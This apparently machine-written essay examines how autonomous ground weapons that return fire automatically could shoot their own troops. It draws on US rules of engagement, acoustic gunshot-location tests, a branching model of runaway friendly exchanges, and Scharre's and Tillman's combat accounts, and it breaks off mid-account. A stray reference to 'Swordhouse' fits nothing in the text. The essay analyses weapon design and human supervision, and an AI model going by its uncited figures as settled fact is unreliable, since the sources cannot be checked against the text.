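# Friendly fire from autonomous weapons that follow simple engagement rules in ground combat

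## Friendly fire, engagement rules and autonomous weapons

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is an attack on one's own or allied forces by a side that meant to hit the enemy. Armies try to prevent it with training, identification equipment and rules about when troops may shoot. Autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a person approving each one, complicate prevention because someone has to program in advance what they do when they come under fire.

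Suppose two patrols from the same army are out at night, a few hundred metres apart. One has drifted off its route, and neither knows the other is there. A soldier in the lost patrol sees movement along a tree line, mistakes it for the enemy and fires a burst. The patrol at the tree line has a small tracked robot armed with a machine gun. The robot's microphones and cameras locate the muzzle flash almost at once, and the sensor data are correct about where the burst came from and where it was heading. Firing back may well kill soldiers from the robot's own side, but if it holds fire and the shooter was an enemy, the patrol faces the next burst with one gun fewer.

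Being shot at shows that someone is firing, but not that the shooter is an enemy. A weapon under a *return-fire rule* (an instruction to engage the source of incoming fire without first establishing whose it is) treats any shooter as an enemy. How much harm this does depends on how often friendly troops fire towards each other, what else the weapon can sense, and whether anyone can stop it.

### What soldiers may shoot at

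A military's *rules of engagement* are its orders on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. The US Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy of its 2005 standing rules under the Freedom of Information Act. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a handbook chapter for US military lawyers, explains how the rules work and treats the 2005 version as still current.

Under these rules, US troops can have two quite different grounds for opening fire. One is status. Once the proper US authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members whatever they happen to be doing, unless they are surrendering or out of the fight through wounds or sickness. The other ground is conduct: troops may use force in self-defence against anyone who commits a *hostile act* or shows *hostile intent*. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces,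 or other people and property that it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. (Imminent need not mean immediate, and troops judge it on all the facts they have at the time.)

Identity matters much more when soldiers attack people for their status than for their conduct. To attack someone for belonging to the enemy's army, a soldier has to establish that the person belongs to it. Human Rights Watch's *Rules of Engagement for U.S. Military Forces in Iraq* reproduces the text of the rules card that US commanders issued to soldiers and marines for the 2003 war. The card required *positive identification* before an attack on the declared enemy, meaning a reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military one. A soldier who lacked it had to refer the decision to the next higher commander.

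Self-defence depends on what the other person is doing. Under a literal reading of the definition, the lost patrol's burst is a hostile act, because it is a use of force against US forces (if the patrols are American) and the definition has no exception for attackers on the same side. Presumably nobody who drafted it wanted American patrols to shoot at each other. Soldiers also rely on whatever else they know, such as what they heard in the briefing or over the radio, the sound of a familiar rifle, or someone shouting in English. A robot with only a return-fire rule lacks this knowledge.

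*Combat identification* is the process of deciding whether a detected person, vehicle or aircraft is friendly, enemy or neutral; positive identification is the standard that the process has to meet before an attack. Some equipment helps. *Identification friend or foe* (IFF) sends a coded question and treats a correct coded reply as proof of a friend, while *friendly-force tracking* is a network that shows the reported positions of one's own units. Misidentification is nonetheless a leading cause of fratricide, according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.)

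### Why self-defence is not an order to shoot back

Armies make the right of self-defence broad. The US standing rules give unit commanders an "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Higher commanders can forbid particular weapons or tactics for a mission, but no such restriction removes a unit's right to defend itself. Almost the only other limit is that a unit commander may restrict self-defence by individual members of the unit.

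The reasons are mostly practical. Troops under attack may have no way to reach a higher headquarters. They also need rules they can remember and apply under stress, which is why the handbook warns drafters against heavily qualified language. Soldiers also often fire in self-defence. In conflicts like Afghanistan, Gaston (2017) writes, most international soldiers who fired their weapons did so after an ambush or a bomb, or as a suicide bomber sped towards their checkpoint. Their authority typically came from the right of self-defence or from the closely related permission to respond to hostile acts and hostile intent. If an army made its soldiers prove the identity of every ambusher before shooting, it would lose many soldiers.

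Unlike a robot with a return-fire rule, a soldier with permission to fire can decline to use it, and the American permission comes with conditions. When time and circumstances allow, troops should warn those threatening them and give them a chance to stop or withdraw. Troops may use force in self-defence only while the hostile act or the show of hostile intent continues. The force may be heavier than the attack that provoked it, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what a decisive response requires.

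Soldiers also use the time before firing to gather information about a possible target. Military lawyers call this *escalation of force*, and the handbook's example is a traffic checkpoint where soldiers slow an approaching car with signs, loudspeakers, barriers, lasers or warning shots. The driver's reaction is evidence of intent. According to the handbook, this is much harder on a foot patrol or in a convoy, where soldiers have not prepared the ground, and a patrol already taking fire has even less time. Even so, the soldiers at the tree line could take cover, shout, or ask over the radio whether anyone else is nearby.

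The standing rules oblige a commander to defend the unit by appropriate means. Although "obligation" sounds close to an order to return fire, getting everyone behind a wall while someone uses the radio can be a defence. The rules also define self-defence to include defending other US forces in the vicinity. In the night scene, those forces are the ones shooting, so killing them in reply defeats part of the purpose of the right to self-defence.

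The handbook also advises lawyers to keep tactics out of rules of engagement, because such rules set boundaries and should not replace a commander's judgement. A return-fire rule in an autonomous weapon instead turns a boundary into an instruction, so the machine fires whenever a soldier would be allowed to.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

No definition of an autonomous weapon is universally accepted, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) identifies the one in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 as the most commonly cited. The current version of the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further ...". Selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack, and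 engaging it means attacking it.

Paul Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who fought in Iraq and Afghanistan. He led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012 and is now an executive at CNAS.

In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) considers the explanation of a "specific target group" the most significant clarification in the 2023 text. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a general class of target, such as one model of tank, is not. By this distinction, the robot at the tree line is an autonomous weapon. An operator who sets it to engage whoever fires at the patrol has chosen only a class, people who are shooting, and the robot selects the individual. The definition applies regardless of how sophisticated the robot's software is.

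A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline for the update fell in early September, so the 2023 text may already have been replaced.

People can stand in several relations to such a weapon. If a person approves each shot, the robot marks the muzzle flash on a screen and waits for a soldier to press the button; engineers call this having a human *in the loop*. A weapon that engages only the targets an operator has selected is *semi-autonomous* in the Department's terms. (The category is wider than it sounds. It also takes in fire-and-forget missiles, which nobody may be able to call back after launch, because a person chose the target beforehand.)

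A *supervised autonomous weapon* fires without waiting for approval while a person watches and can stop it, which puts the human *on the loop*. The Patriot air defence system and the Aegis system on US Navy ships can both run this way. The Department's definition requires that the operator be able to step in before damage reaches unacceptable levels. This standard is hard to meet with a machine gun at a few hundred metres. If the robot responds within a second, its first burst may already do unacceptable damage, and the supervisor can at best prevent a second one.

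An autonomous weapon may also operate with nobody approving or watching its attacks, perhaps because the enemy is jamming the radio link. US policy does not forbid this. As CNAS points out, the directive has never required a person in or on the loop. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials.

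According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones because of doctrine and policy, with nothing in the machine to enforce the limit. A change of orders could therefore make such a weapon autonomous without any change to its hardware.

The Department calls what might happen at the tree line an *unintended engagement*, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. This could happen even if the robot works as designed, detecting the burst, locating it and shooting accurately.

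CNAS rates the risk of unintended engagements against friendly or allied forces higher for autonomous weapons than for semi-autonomous ones, because an autonomous weapon selects targets itself. In the same paper, CNAS expects better AI identification to reduce friendly fire, partly because human operators now make so many of the mistakes. These claims are compatible because removing the person removes one check, and good identification software might add a better one, but only if the weapon uses it before firing.

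Much of the public argument over autonomous weapons is about ethics rather than friendly fire. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. An army with no ethical qualms would still worry about friendly fire out of self-interest.

### Simple rules and learned classifiers

A *rule-based system* follows explicit if-then conditions that its programmers wrote in advance. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, gave the example of the Phalanx, a large rapid-fire gun on warships, in an interview with Schneider (*Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*). When more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator can switch on an algorithm that aims and fires the gun automatically. Horowitz describes such systems as essentially deterministic, "good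 old-fashioned AI", and says they have been in use since the early 1980s.

A *learned classifier* is software trained on examples to assign a label, such as "tank" or "friendly soldier", to sensor data. Developers give it many labelled images rather than a written description of what a tank looks like, and training adjusts the software until its labels mostly match those on the images.

A weapon can use a learned classifier and still follow a very simple rule. Horowitz gives the example of a loitering munition, a flying weapon that searches an area for a target. It arrives, switches on its sensor and runs a classifier on one image after another. If the classifier labels an image "Russian tank", the munition attacks. Otherwise, it moves on to the next image. Only the labelling is learned, and a single if-then condition links the label to the attack. CNAS describes a similar arrangement in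 earlier weapons, which compared what their sensors picked up with a library of approved targets and attacked only if they found a match.

An engineer could build the robot at the tree line in the same way. A classifier trained on recordings would separate gunshots from echoes and backfiring engines, and a rule would follow it: if the label is "incoming fire", engage the source. Now suppose that the classifier is perfect. On the night in question it labels the lost patrol's burst as incoming fire, which is true, and the robot shoots at the lost patrol. More training data would do nothing to prevent this, because the error is in what the rule does with the label. Preventing it takes a different label, friend or enemy, and a condition in the rule that depends on it. (Recognising equipment does not quite supply that label either. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank.)

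Two soldiers in the same situation may judge it differently, but a thousand robots running the same program can all make the same mistake. Engineers call this a *correlated failure*.

Several kinds of evidence help estimate the size of the danger, but none is sufficient alone. Reasoning about the engagement rule can establish that friendly fire is possible. Soldiers' accounts and official investigations record how troops come to fire on their own side, and casualty counts and experiments on people help indicate how often they do. Automated air defence has been used for decades, but against aircraft and missiles rather than infantry. Drones and armed ground robots now in service are closer to the weapons considered here, and tests of autonomous targeting give some measure of its reliability.

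## Why a rule to shoot back can hit friendly troops

A machine with a return-fire rule must quickly detect a shot, work out where it came from, conclude that the shooter was aiming at the machine or its unit, treat the shooter as hostile, and fire. A mistake at any of these steps can make it target friendly troops. Better sensors would prevent some of these mistakes, but would not help much when a friendly soldier really is shooting at the machine.

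### A published version of the rule

In *Humanitarian Algorithms*, independent researcher Musandu (2014) proposes a safety protocol for lethal autonomous weapons that includes such a rule. Under its attack-aggressor rule, one of fourteen "switching rules", a weapon that detects hostile action responds by "attacking the originating aggressor or their supporting structures". The proposal is an outline without computer code, so it shows how a designer might phrase the rule but is not evidence of what any army has built.

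Musandu's design does take friendly forces into account. Before any switching rule applies, the weapon compiles a record of the target, which Musandu calls a codified key. It contains a time stamp, the sensor readings, a label for the target (hostile, friend, neutral or undetermined) and a list of friendly systems nearby. The record then triggers whichever switching rule fits. If it triggers more than one, the weapon's command module registers a "key clash" and waits for a fresh record. For example, if a patrol that the weapon has recognised as friendly fires at it, the record might trigger both the attack-aggressor rule and the rule against forbidden attacks, and the weapon would wait.

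The protocol has no test for hostility. Musandu lists evidence the weapon might use, including a target's location, behaviour, movement, markings and sound, but doesn't say how much of it makes a target hostile. The attack-aggressor rule has no exception for friends. On one reading, it is a plain return-fire rule, triggered by incoming fire alone. On another, the weapon attacks only a source it has already labelled hostile, which is safer only if the label rests on something besides the shooting. A friendly patrol lost in the dark would probably start out as "undetermined", and if it opened fire, its own shots would be the strongest evidence that it was hostile. No second rule would apply, so there would be no conflict between rules to make the weapon wait.

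The protocol also has a rule for calling off a mistaken attack. In Musandu's example, a missile is already in flight when its target, apparently a man planting a roadside bomb, turns out to be a toddler playing marbles. The rule might work for a missile with a good camera and several seconds left to fly, but not for a rifle bullet, which can't be called back and covers 300 metres in roughly half a second.

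### From the sound of a shot to a burst in reply

A typical military rifle makes two sounds when fired. The muzzle blast spreads out from the gun at the speed of sound, while the bullet, which travels faster, trails a cone-shaped shock wave. *Shooter Localization and Weapon Classification with Soldier-Wearable Networked Sensors* (Volgyesi, Balogh and colleagues, 2007) describes a system that uses both sounds to locate shooters with small sets of microphones, some fixed to helmets. In an independent evaluation at the US Army's Aberdeen Test Center, soldiers fired 196 shots from 50 to 300 metres away, with ten sensors in place.

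The system detected every shot in the test, but it also registered muzzle blasts from artillery on a nearby range. Gunshot sensors in cities have a similar problem with fireworks. *Scalable Bayesian inference for self-excitatory stochastic processes* (2020) draws on recordings from Washington, D.C., between 2006 and 2019, and attributes over a third of the full set of more than 85,000 events to fireworks and celebratory gunfire. If a robot has a return-fire rule, a harmless bang can cause it to fire on friendly troops who are standing where the sound came from, and they may well be there, since they have artillery too.

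Locating the shooter was harder than detecting the shot. The Aberdeen results list separately how far the estimated line of fire passed from the shooter and how far the shooter's estimated position was from the real one.

| Distance of the firing line | Average gap between shooter and estimated line of fire | Average error in estimated position |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.9 m | 2.2 m |
| 100 m | 1.3 m | 8.7 m |
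| 200 m | 2.7 m | 32.8 m |
| 300 m | 6.3 m | 70.6 m |

At long range, the system measured direction fairly well but distance badly, partly because of echoes. A shock wave bouncing off a nearby object could reach the microphones before the real muzzle blast, and the software then treated the echo as the blast and placed the shooter too close. Volgyesi and colleagues later adjusted the software, and current equipment presumably does better than a prototype from 2007. But a lone robot is more like a single sensor than a group of ten. Working alone, the individual sensors located only 42% of the shots from 50 and 100 metres, and the worst error in distance was about 90 metres.

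How much an error in the estimated distance to a shooter matters depends on the weapon. A machine gun fires along a bearing, and its bullets keep going even if the robot has the distance wrong. With a grenade launcher, a 70-metre error could drop the grenade on a neighbouring platoon. The same error would also make a map of friendly positions unreliable as a check, because a friendly shooter would appear to be on empty ground. Even a sideways error of six metres can place the shooter in the wrong house.

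Sensors spread over a wide area do better. Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues (2021), in *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment*, analysed test shots in Pittsburgh for their employer, ShotSpotter, which makes gunshot-location systems for police. With six or more sensors, the system could place 96% of shots within 15 metres. They report that large errors can occur when the system uses an echo off a building or treats two sensors' recordings of different shots as the same shot. Matching recordings becomes harder with more shots and shooters, so a firefight is about the worst case.

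A camera helps the robot estimate the distance to a shooter, because the muzzle flash marks the moment of firing and the delay before the bang gives the distance. But if two soldiers fire half a second apart and the robot pairs the flash from one shot with the bang from the other, its estimate is wrong by about 170 metres. Ricochets can also mislead it. After a bullet glances off a wall, the shock wave along its new path points back to the wall instead of the gun, and a friendly squad may be sheltering beside that wall.

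Now suppose the robot detects and locates every shot perfectly. An enemy squad holds a farmhouse, with a friendly platoon to the west of it and the robot's patrol to the east. The platoon shoots at the farmhouse, and the bullets that miss fly over the robot. The robot can reconstruct their path quite precisely (at Aberdeen, the estimated lines of fire passed within about a metre of the actual targets on average). But the path doesn't show whom the platoon was trying to hit, because the farmhouse and the robot lie on the same line. If the robot shoots back along that line, its own misses will reach the platoon, which will then have equally good reason to think it is under attack.

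The lost patrol is an even harder case, because its soldier *is* aiming at the robot's patrol. The robot is right about the aim, but its sensors cannot detect that the soldier has misidentified the patrol.

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Scharre said that AI could probably become better than people at telling whether someone in a dark alley is holding a rifle or a rake. Scharre thinks it is much harder to tell whether a person with a rifle is an enemy combatant, because that depends on context, such as whether local civilians carry rifles against bandits. A muzzle flash shows that someone has fired a gun, but it gives the robot little evidence of which side that person is on.

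When the robot fires back at a muzzle flash, the burst can also strike people near the shooter. Musandu's wording extends the attack to the aggressor's "supporting structures", which could include a building where the rest of the lost patrol is taking cover.

### How often the rule picks a friend

As a hypothetical example, suppose a robot detects incoming fire 1,000 times, locates the source correctly each time and always shoots back. If friendly troops are the source 2% of the time, the robot attacks its own side 20 times. In a town at night, where two companies have become intermingled, friendly troops might be the source 15% of the time. The same robot, with the same rule, software and sensors, would then attack its own side 150 times.

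So the rule's error rate depends on how much of the incoming fire comes from friendly troops. On a firing range where every incoming shot represents enemy fire, the robot would never attack friendly troops. An engineer could truthfully report that 98% of the robot's return fire was aimed at the enemy, but a commander who relied on that figure in the town would be badly misled.

The same numbers give a rough test of when shooting back at once is worth it. In the 2% case, the robot answers 49 enemy bursts for each friendly one, so an immediate reply does more good than harm if the harm of attacking a friendly unit is less than 49 times the benefit of answering an enemy burst immediately. In the 15% case, this break-even ratio falls to about 5.7. In general, it is (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the friendly share of incoming fire. The relevant benefit is that of shooting now instead of a few seconds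 later, which is probably much smaller than that of shooting now instead of never.

Nobody can specify these values precisely. But the test depends heavily on *p*, which a robot cannot determine from a single burst of fire. *p* can also change. Once the robot has fired at a friendly patrol by mistake, the patrol has a reason to shoot at the robot, and the friendly share of incoming fire rises.

### When friendly forces answer each other

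A simple model shows how far this can go. Start with one stray burst, and suppose that each burst provokes on average *r* further bursts from friendly forces. The first burst leads to *r* replies, these lead to *r*² more, and so on. When *r* is below 1, the expected total, counting the stray burst itself, is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

At *r* = 0.5 this comes to 2 bursts, and at *r* = 0.9 to 10. When *r* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. A real exchange would then continue until one side had destroyed the other, the ammunition ran out or somebody ordered a stop.

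Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for infections. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, studied diseases in which each case infects fewer than one other person on average, so every chain of infection eventually dies out. *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* explains that in models of this type, an average above one makes a runaway outbreak possible but not certain.

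Suppose that each robot within earshot of a friendly burst has a 0.3 probability of firing a burst in response. With two other robots in earshot, *r*, the average number of bursts that each burst triggers, is 0.6, and a stray burst leads to 2.5 bursts on average, including the first. With three, *r* is 0.9 and the average total is 10. With four, *r* is 1.2 and the expected total has no limit, even though each robot is no more likely to respond than before. To keep *r* below 1 with four robots in earshot, each would have to respond less than a quarter of the time.

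A unit could see several stray bursts end harmlessly and wrongly conclude that its robots were safe together. With three robots, about a third of stray bursts (0.7³, or 34%) draw no reply, even though the average exchange is ten bursts long. With four, if the robots respond independently, which copies of the same software may not do, the firing eventually stops after about 60% of stray bursts and continues after the other 40%.

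Some data on civilian gunfire fit this kind of model. Loeffler and Flaxman (2016), in *Is Gun Violence Contagious?*, analysed 9,410 shootings that acoustic sensors recorded in Washington between 2010 and 2012. They had to separate shootings that triggered others from shootings that merely clustered in the same neighbourhoods at the same hours. They estimated that each shooting triggered another 0.13 on average, so 100 initial shootings would become about 115. This total comes from the same formula, 1/(1 − 0.13) ≈ 1.15, so it is not a separate test of their model. The triggered shootings followed the first on a scale of about ten minutes and 126 metres, which Loeffler and Flaxman thought looked more like individual gunfights than a spreading epidemic.

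*Scalable Bayesian inference for self-excitatory stochastic processes* later analyzed more than 55,000 gunshots and put the figure at 0.153. Adding back the days around New Year and the Fourth of July raised it to 0.344, because fireworks and celebratory shots come in cascades. Even 0.153 may overstate how often people shoot back, since some apparent replies could be the same person firing again.

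These low values should not reassure an army. Most gunfire in Washington is not part of a battle, and most people who hear it are not carrying loaded weapons with instructions to return fire, as a robot with a return-fire rule would be. If such robots always return fire, having just one other robot within earshot gives *r* = 1.

The model leaves out several things that change *r* during an exchange of fire. *r* falls when soldiers take cover or recognise each other's voices. It may also fall because fewer people are left to join in. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found fewer long chains of monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo than their models predicted, possibly because each outbreak was using up the people nearby who could still catch the disease. In a friendly exchange of fire, fewer people may be left because some have been killed. But *r* could easily rise in the first seconds, as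 soldiers who did not notice the first burst hear the second and join in.

Speed makes these exchanges of fire harder to stop. If robots answer within a second, ten successive replies take less than ten seconds. Scharre compares fast autonomous warfare to automated share trading, where competing programs have caused sudden crashes and stock exchanges have installed circuit breakers that halt trading. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that war has no such "timeout". *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (Leys, 2020) describes another case, in which two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other and raised the price of a textbook about flies to $23.7 million.

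Scharre and Leys both worry mainly about machines on opposing sides. Unlike enemies, two units of the same army share a commander who can order both to cease fire. But the commander has to realise what is happening and reach both units, including their robots, in the few seconds available.

### What a soldier can add

Often the most useful thing a soldier can add to the rule is a radio call asking whether anyone is shooting towards the tree line. If the lost patrol hears the question and knows roughly where it is, its answer may clear up the mistake. If it is sure that it is somewhere else, it will answer no, and the call will make matters worse.

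Knowing where other units should be helps in the farmhouse case. A soldier who remembers that a friendly platoon is on the far side can guess that the bullets overhead are that platoon's missed shots, but a robot without that information cannot. The same knowledge is misleading when a unit has strayed, because fire from the north looks hostile if the map shows no friendly troops there.

Soldiers may also recognise a familiar weapon by its sound, and machines can too. The Aberdeen system correctly identified every AK-47 shot it located and 96% of those from the American M16 rifle, although the two sound much alike to a novice. It usually confused the M4 carbine with the M249 machine gun, but US troops carry both, so this error would not cause it to mistake a friend for an enemy. Sound cannot distinguish the two sides when both carry the same rifles, and identifying well-separated shots on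 a test range is far easier than identifying shots in a firefight.

Pausing before shooting back also gives a soldier time to get evidence beyond the first burst, such as a shout in English, a flare, or a second burst that is plainly heading for the farmhouse. The soldier can use that time to consider whether an attack from that direction makes sense.

Scharre illustrates this kind of reasoning with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov knew the system was new and did not trust it. An opening attack with only five missiles also seemed absurd to him. He called the radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and reported a malfunction. Scharre argues that an automatic system would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

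Rodriguez objected that current language models can use this sort of context and might have reached Petrov's conclusion. Scharre agreed that they might, but asked how reliably. Under a return-fire rule, it makes no difference how reliably a machine can interpret context, because the rule doesn't take context into account.

### The case for shooting back at once

Soldiers do not always pause either, because armies train them not to. The US Army's drill for a squad under fire comes close to an order to return fire, even if the right of self-defence may not be one. *Battle Drills*, an appendix to an Army manual, describes how soldiers who come under fire immediately take the nearest cover and "return fire in the direction of contact". It defines a battle drill as an action that a group carries out rapidly "without applying a deliberate decision-making process".

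The Army grades units by the same priorities. To meet the standard in *Squad and Platoon Battle Drills*, a unit must return fire immediately, but its leader only has to be able to point out half of the enemy positions and identify the types of weapons. The Army evidently wants soldiers to shoot back before anyone fully understands the situation. Task & Purpose, a military news site, calls the current version of this battle drill the most important one because it trains soldiers to survive the first moments of contact.

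Shooting back immediately forces the enemy to duck instead of taking time to aim. A few seconds of hesitation may get several soldiers killed. In an ordinary fight, with the enemy in front and friendly units where everyone expects them, nearly all incoming fire is hostile. In the 2% illustration, a unit that held back every time would delay returning fire on the enemy 980 times to avoid attacking friendly troops 20 times.

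The argument from speed is stronger for a robot, because it can return fire before a soldier has reached cover. Leys argues that if too many missiles are approaching a warship too fast for a sailor to handle, leaving the sailor in charge may doom the crew, while a computer may save the ship. Militaries also face pressure from competitors. Scharre quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

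A rule that a robot may only shoot back protects much less against fratricide than against starting a war, because in fratricide a confused friend has usually fired first. Leys sensibly proposes that, in some crises between states, autonomous weapons should have to absorb the first blow before they respond, so that a machine does not start a war. Leys also quotes a warning from Scharre's book *Army of None* that a robot limited to self-defence "could still end up firing in situations where humans wished it hadn't".

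The Army's drill begins when "the enemy initiates fires on the platoon/squad", so it applies only when the shooter is an enemy. In training, the instructor has already settled who the shooter is, but in combat soldiers have to judge this for themselves, and they sometimes get it wrong. An engineer who copies the drill into a robot can easily copy the response and leave out the condition that the shooter is an enemy.

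The case for the rule therefore holds where something other than the robot makes the condition very likely to be true. A robot guarding a fixed position might face open ground that its commander has closed to friendly troops, while every neighbouring unit is dug in and knows about the restriction. Fire from that ground would almost certainly be hostile, and shooting back at once could save the people behind the robot. The case is much weaker at night, in towns, or wherever patrols move near one another, and it fails in the farmhouse example even if nobody is lost.

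How long the robot can wait before shooting back also depends on whom it is protecting. A five-second delay may get soldiers killed if a patrol is pinned down beside it. When the robot is alone, the same delay risks only the machine, and very few commanders would knowingly sacrifice a friendly soldier to save a robot.

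## What soldiers and investigators report

During the American troop surge in Iraq in 2007 and 2008, Paul Scharre was on a small team working with US advisers to Iraqi troops. One day in Diyala province, they went to help Iraqi police who were reportedly fighting al-Qaeda in Iraq, but they came under fire, probably from the police. In *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons, Scharre uses the episode to show why the rule "if someone shoots at you, then they're hostile" can fail.

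### A firefight in Diyala

The shooting stopped after about half an hour, when the convoy reached the town centre. Iraqi soldiers walked into the deserted marketplace while the American advisers covered them from gun trucks. As the soldiers dragged a wounded civilian to safety, someone on a roof opened fire, hitting one of the soldiers and killing the civilian. The soldiers shot back. Then people Scharre couldn't see began shooting from further down the street, and the Iraqi troops answered with heavy fire.

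US Apache helicopter crews radioed that they were coming in to attack the people on the rooftops. At the last minute they called off the attack, because from the air it looked as if two friendly groups were shooting at each other. Word then came that the people at the far end of the street were probably Iraqi police. Some were auxiliaries in civilian clothes, carrying AK-47s.

The Iraqi soldiers in the marketplace did roughly what a machine following a return-fire rule would have done, so the machine would hardly have been worse. The helicopter crews did better because they could see both ends of the street. A sensor on one of the trucks could have located every shot perfectly and still not shown both ends.

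Scharre concludes that a weapon programmed to shoot back when fired upon "would guarantee fratricide" in confusing ground wars. Over a long campaign, this is nearly right. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 2% of incoming fire comes from friendly troops and that exchanges of fire are independent. The probability that the robot attacks its own side at least once in *n* exchanges is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes one half at 35 exchanges and reaches 87% at 100. One firefight in Diyala is not enough evidence to establish whether 2% is the right figure.

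Scharre never found out who had fired from the roof, or whether the police had shot at the convoy by accident. People in police uniforms had carried out sectarian killings in nearby villages, so some of the men running away with rifles may have been both police and insurgents, and it is unclear what label even a perfect classifier should have given them. Scharre writes that during his year in Iraq, he never aimed his rifle at a person he could say for certain was an insurgent.

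According to Scharre, a machine would need something like human intelligence, at least within warfare, to understand what people in such a fight intend. He wrote in 2018 that no such technology was on the horizon. That forecast is now out of date because AI models have become far better at interpreting context, but even a much better model in one of the trucks would not have seen what the helicopters saw.

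Designers have to decide whether a machine may return fire. The Cipher Brief's *A Revolution in Artificial Intelligence* lists among the practical questions facing militaries whether a drone may shoot back if it is fired on after jamming has cut it off from its operators. At a Carnegie Council event in 2018, Scharre described a similar problem at sea. If a navy programs its robots to shoot at anything that tries to grab them, two robots might end up shooting each other. He thought that people could at least begin to react to such an incident, because physical machines are slower than software attacking software. That may be true of boats, but people would probably have less time to react to machine guns firing at each other from a few hundred metres apart.

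### The man on the cliff

Scharre's best-known story about context comes from Afghanistan, where he was an Army Ranger on a three-man patrol along a mountain ridge. A man was walking toward them, and the Rangers couldn't tell whether he had a weapon or a radio under his cloak. They had reason to worry because someone who seemed to be herding goats had once used a radio to report their position.

When the patrol lost sight of the man, Scharre moved to find him. He told 80,000 Hours that he ended up above the man, watching him through a crack in the rocks with his sniper rifle ready. The man was sitting with his back to Scharre and talking, perhaps to fighters out of sight or over a radio. Scharre didn't speak the language. He watched for a sign that would settle whether to shoot.

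Then the man began to sing. Scharre relaxed at once, because singing seemed a bizarre way to report on an American patrol. He decided that the man was a goatherd enjoying the view, watched a little longer and left. In *Robots That Kill*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, he says that this small detail changed how he saw the whole situation, and that he finds it hard to imagine a machine making the right call.

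The story shows how much a soldier can learn from evidence that has nothing to do with weapons. No manual lists singing as a sign that someone is harmless, so Scharre had to think about what an enemy scout would plausibly do, and he needed time to keep watching. But a machine might also do reasonably well here. If it understood Pashto, it could have followed what the man was saying, which would have been better evidence than the song.

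The story is weak evidence about friendly fire. The man was apparently a civilian, though Scharre never confirmed it. Nobody had fired, so a robot that could only return fire would not have attacked him. The danger on the cliff came from a rule that lets a weapon attack on suspicion of hostile intent. Scharre addresses fratricide more directly elsewhere in the CFR episode, when he points out that even a person who is definitely holding a rifle "could be friendly forces".

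If the man had been a lost allied soldier who had just fired at the ridge, Scharre would have had far less time to notice anything odd and would probably have been less inclined to look for it.

### Allied guards and a stopped car

US troops and armed Iraqis on their side also shot at each other in incidents other than the Diyala firefight. The Los Angeles Times' *Tensions over deaths of Iraqi civilian forces* reports that volunteer guards died in encounters with American troops. The US military said its forces had no choice but to fire if they perceived a threat or came under fire. Rear Admiral Greg Smith, a military spokesman, cited the confusion that follows when shots are fired in the dark and suspicions that insurgents had infiltrated some volunteer units.

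Smith said it turned out that in some cases guards had indeed been shooting. "What's unknown to us," he said, "is precisely what they thought they were shooting at." These cases closely resemble that of the lost patrol at the tree line. Smith was defending his own side's conduct, though, so it suited him to say that the dead men had fired first.

A US patrol leader gives a different sort of example in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *Guest Perspective*. As his patrol entered an area beside a highway, a gunman began shooting across the road at an Iraqi post, and the Iraqis shot back. The patrol didn't know about the gunman and fired on a car that had stopped about 500 yards away. Drivers often stopped like this to let American vehicles merge into traffic. Afterwards the Iraqi commander was upset that the Americans hadn't gone after the sniper, and none of his men had seen any gunfire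 from the car.

If the patrol attacked because it mistook the sound of the gunfight for an attack from the car, a robot with good microphones could have avoided the mistake by locating the shots away from the car. But it would also have detected two real sources of gunfire, one of them the allied post, and under a return-fire rule it could have chosen between them only by the direction of the bullets.

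Neither account shows how often allies shot at each other, and Swordhouse isn't a case of fratricide. Official investigations are more useful for reconstructing who saw what, and in which order.

### Pat Tillman, April 2004

Pat Tillman left professional American football to join the Army Rangers. On April 22, 2004, men from his own platoon killed him in eastern Afghanistan. The Army investigated the death several times, and in 2007 the Defense Department's inspector general published *Review of Matters Related to the Death of Corporal Patrick Tillman*, which examined the shooting and the Army's handling of it.

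The platoon had split in two because of a broken-down vehicle. Tillman's half drove ahead through a narrow canyon. The other half towed the vehicle along a different route, found it too difficult, and turned back to follow Tillman's half through the canyon. The terrain blocked the radios, so Tillman's group didn't know about the change.

Attackers in the hills then ambushed the second group inside the canyon. Tillman's group heard the fighting and went back to help. Tillman climbed onto a ridge with a young Ranger, Bryan O'Neal, and an allied Afghan militiaman. The Afghan fired his AK-47 over the heads of the Rangers below, towards the opposite slope.

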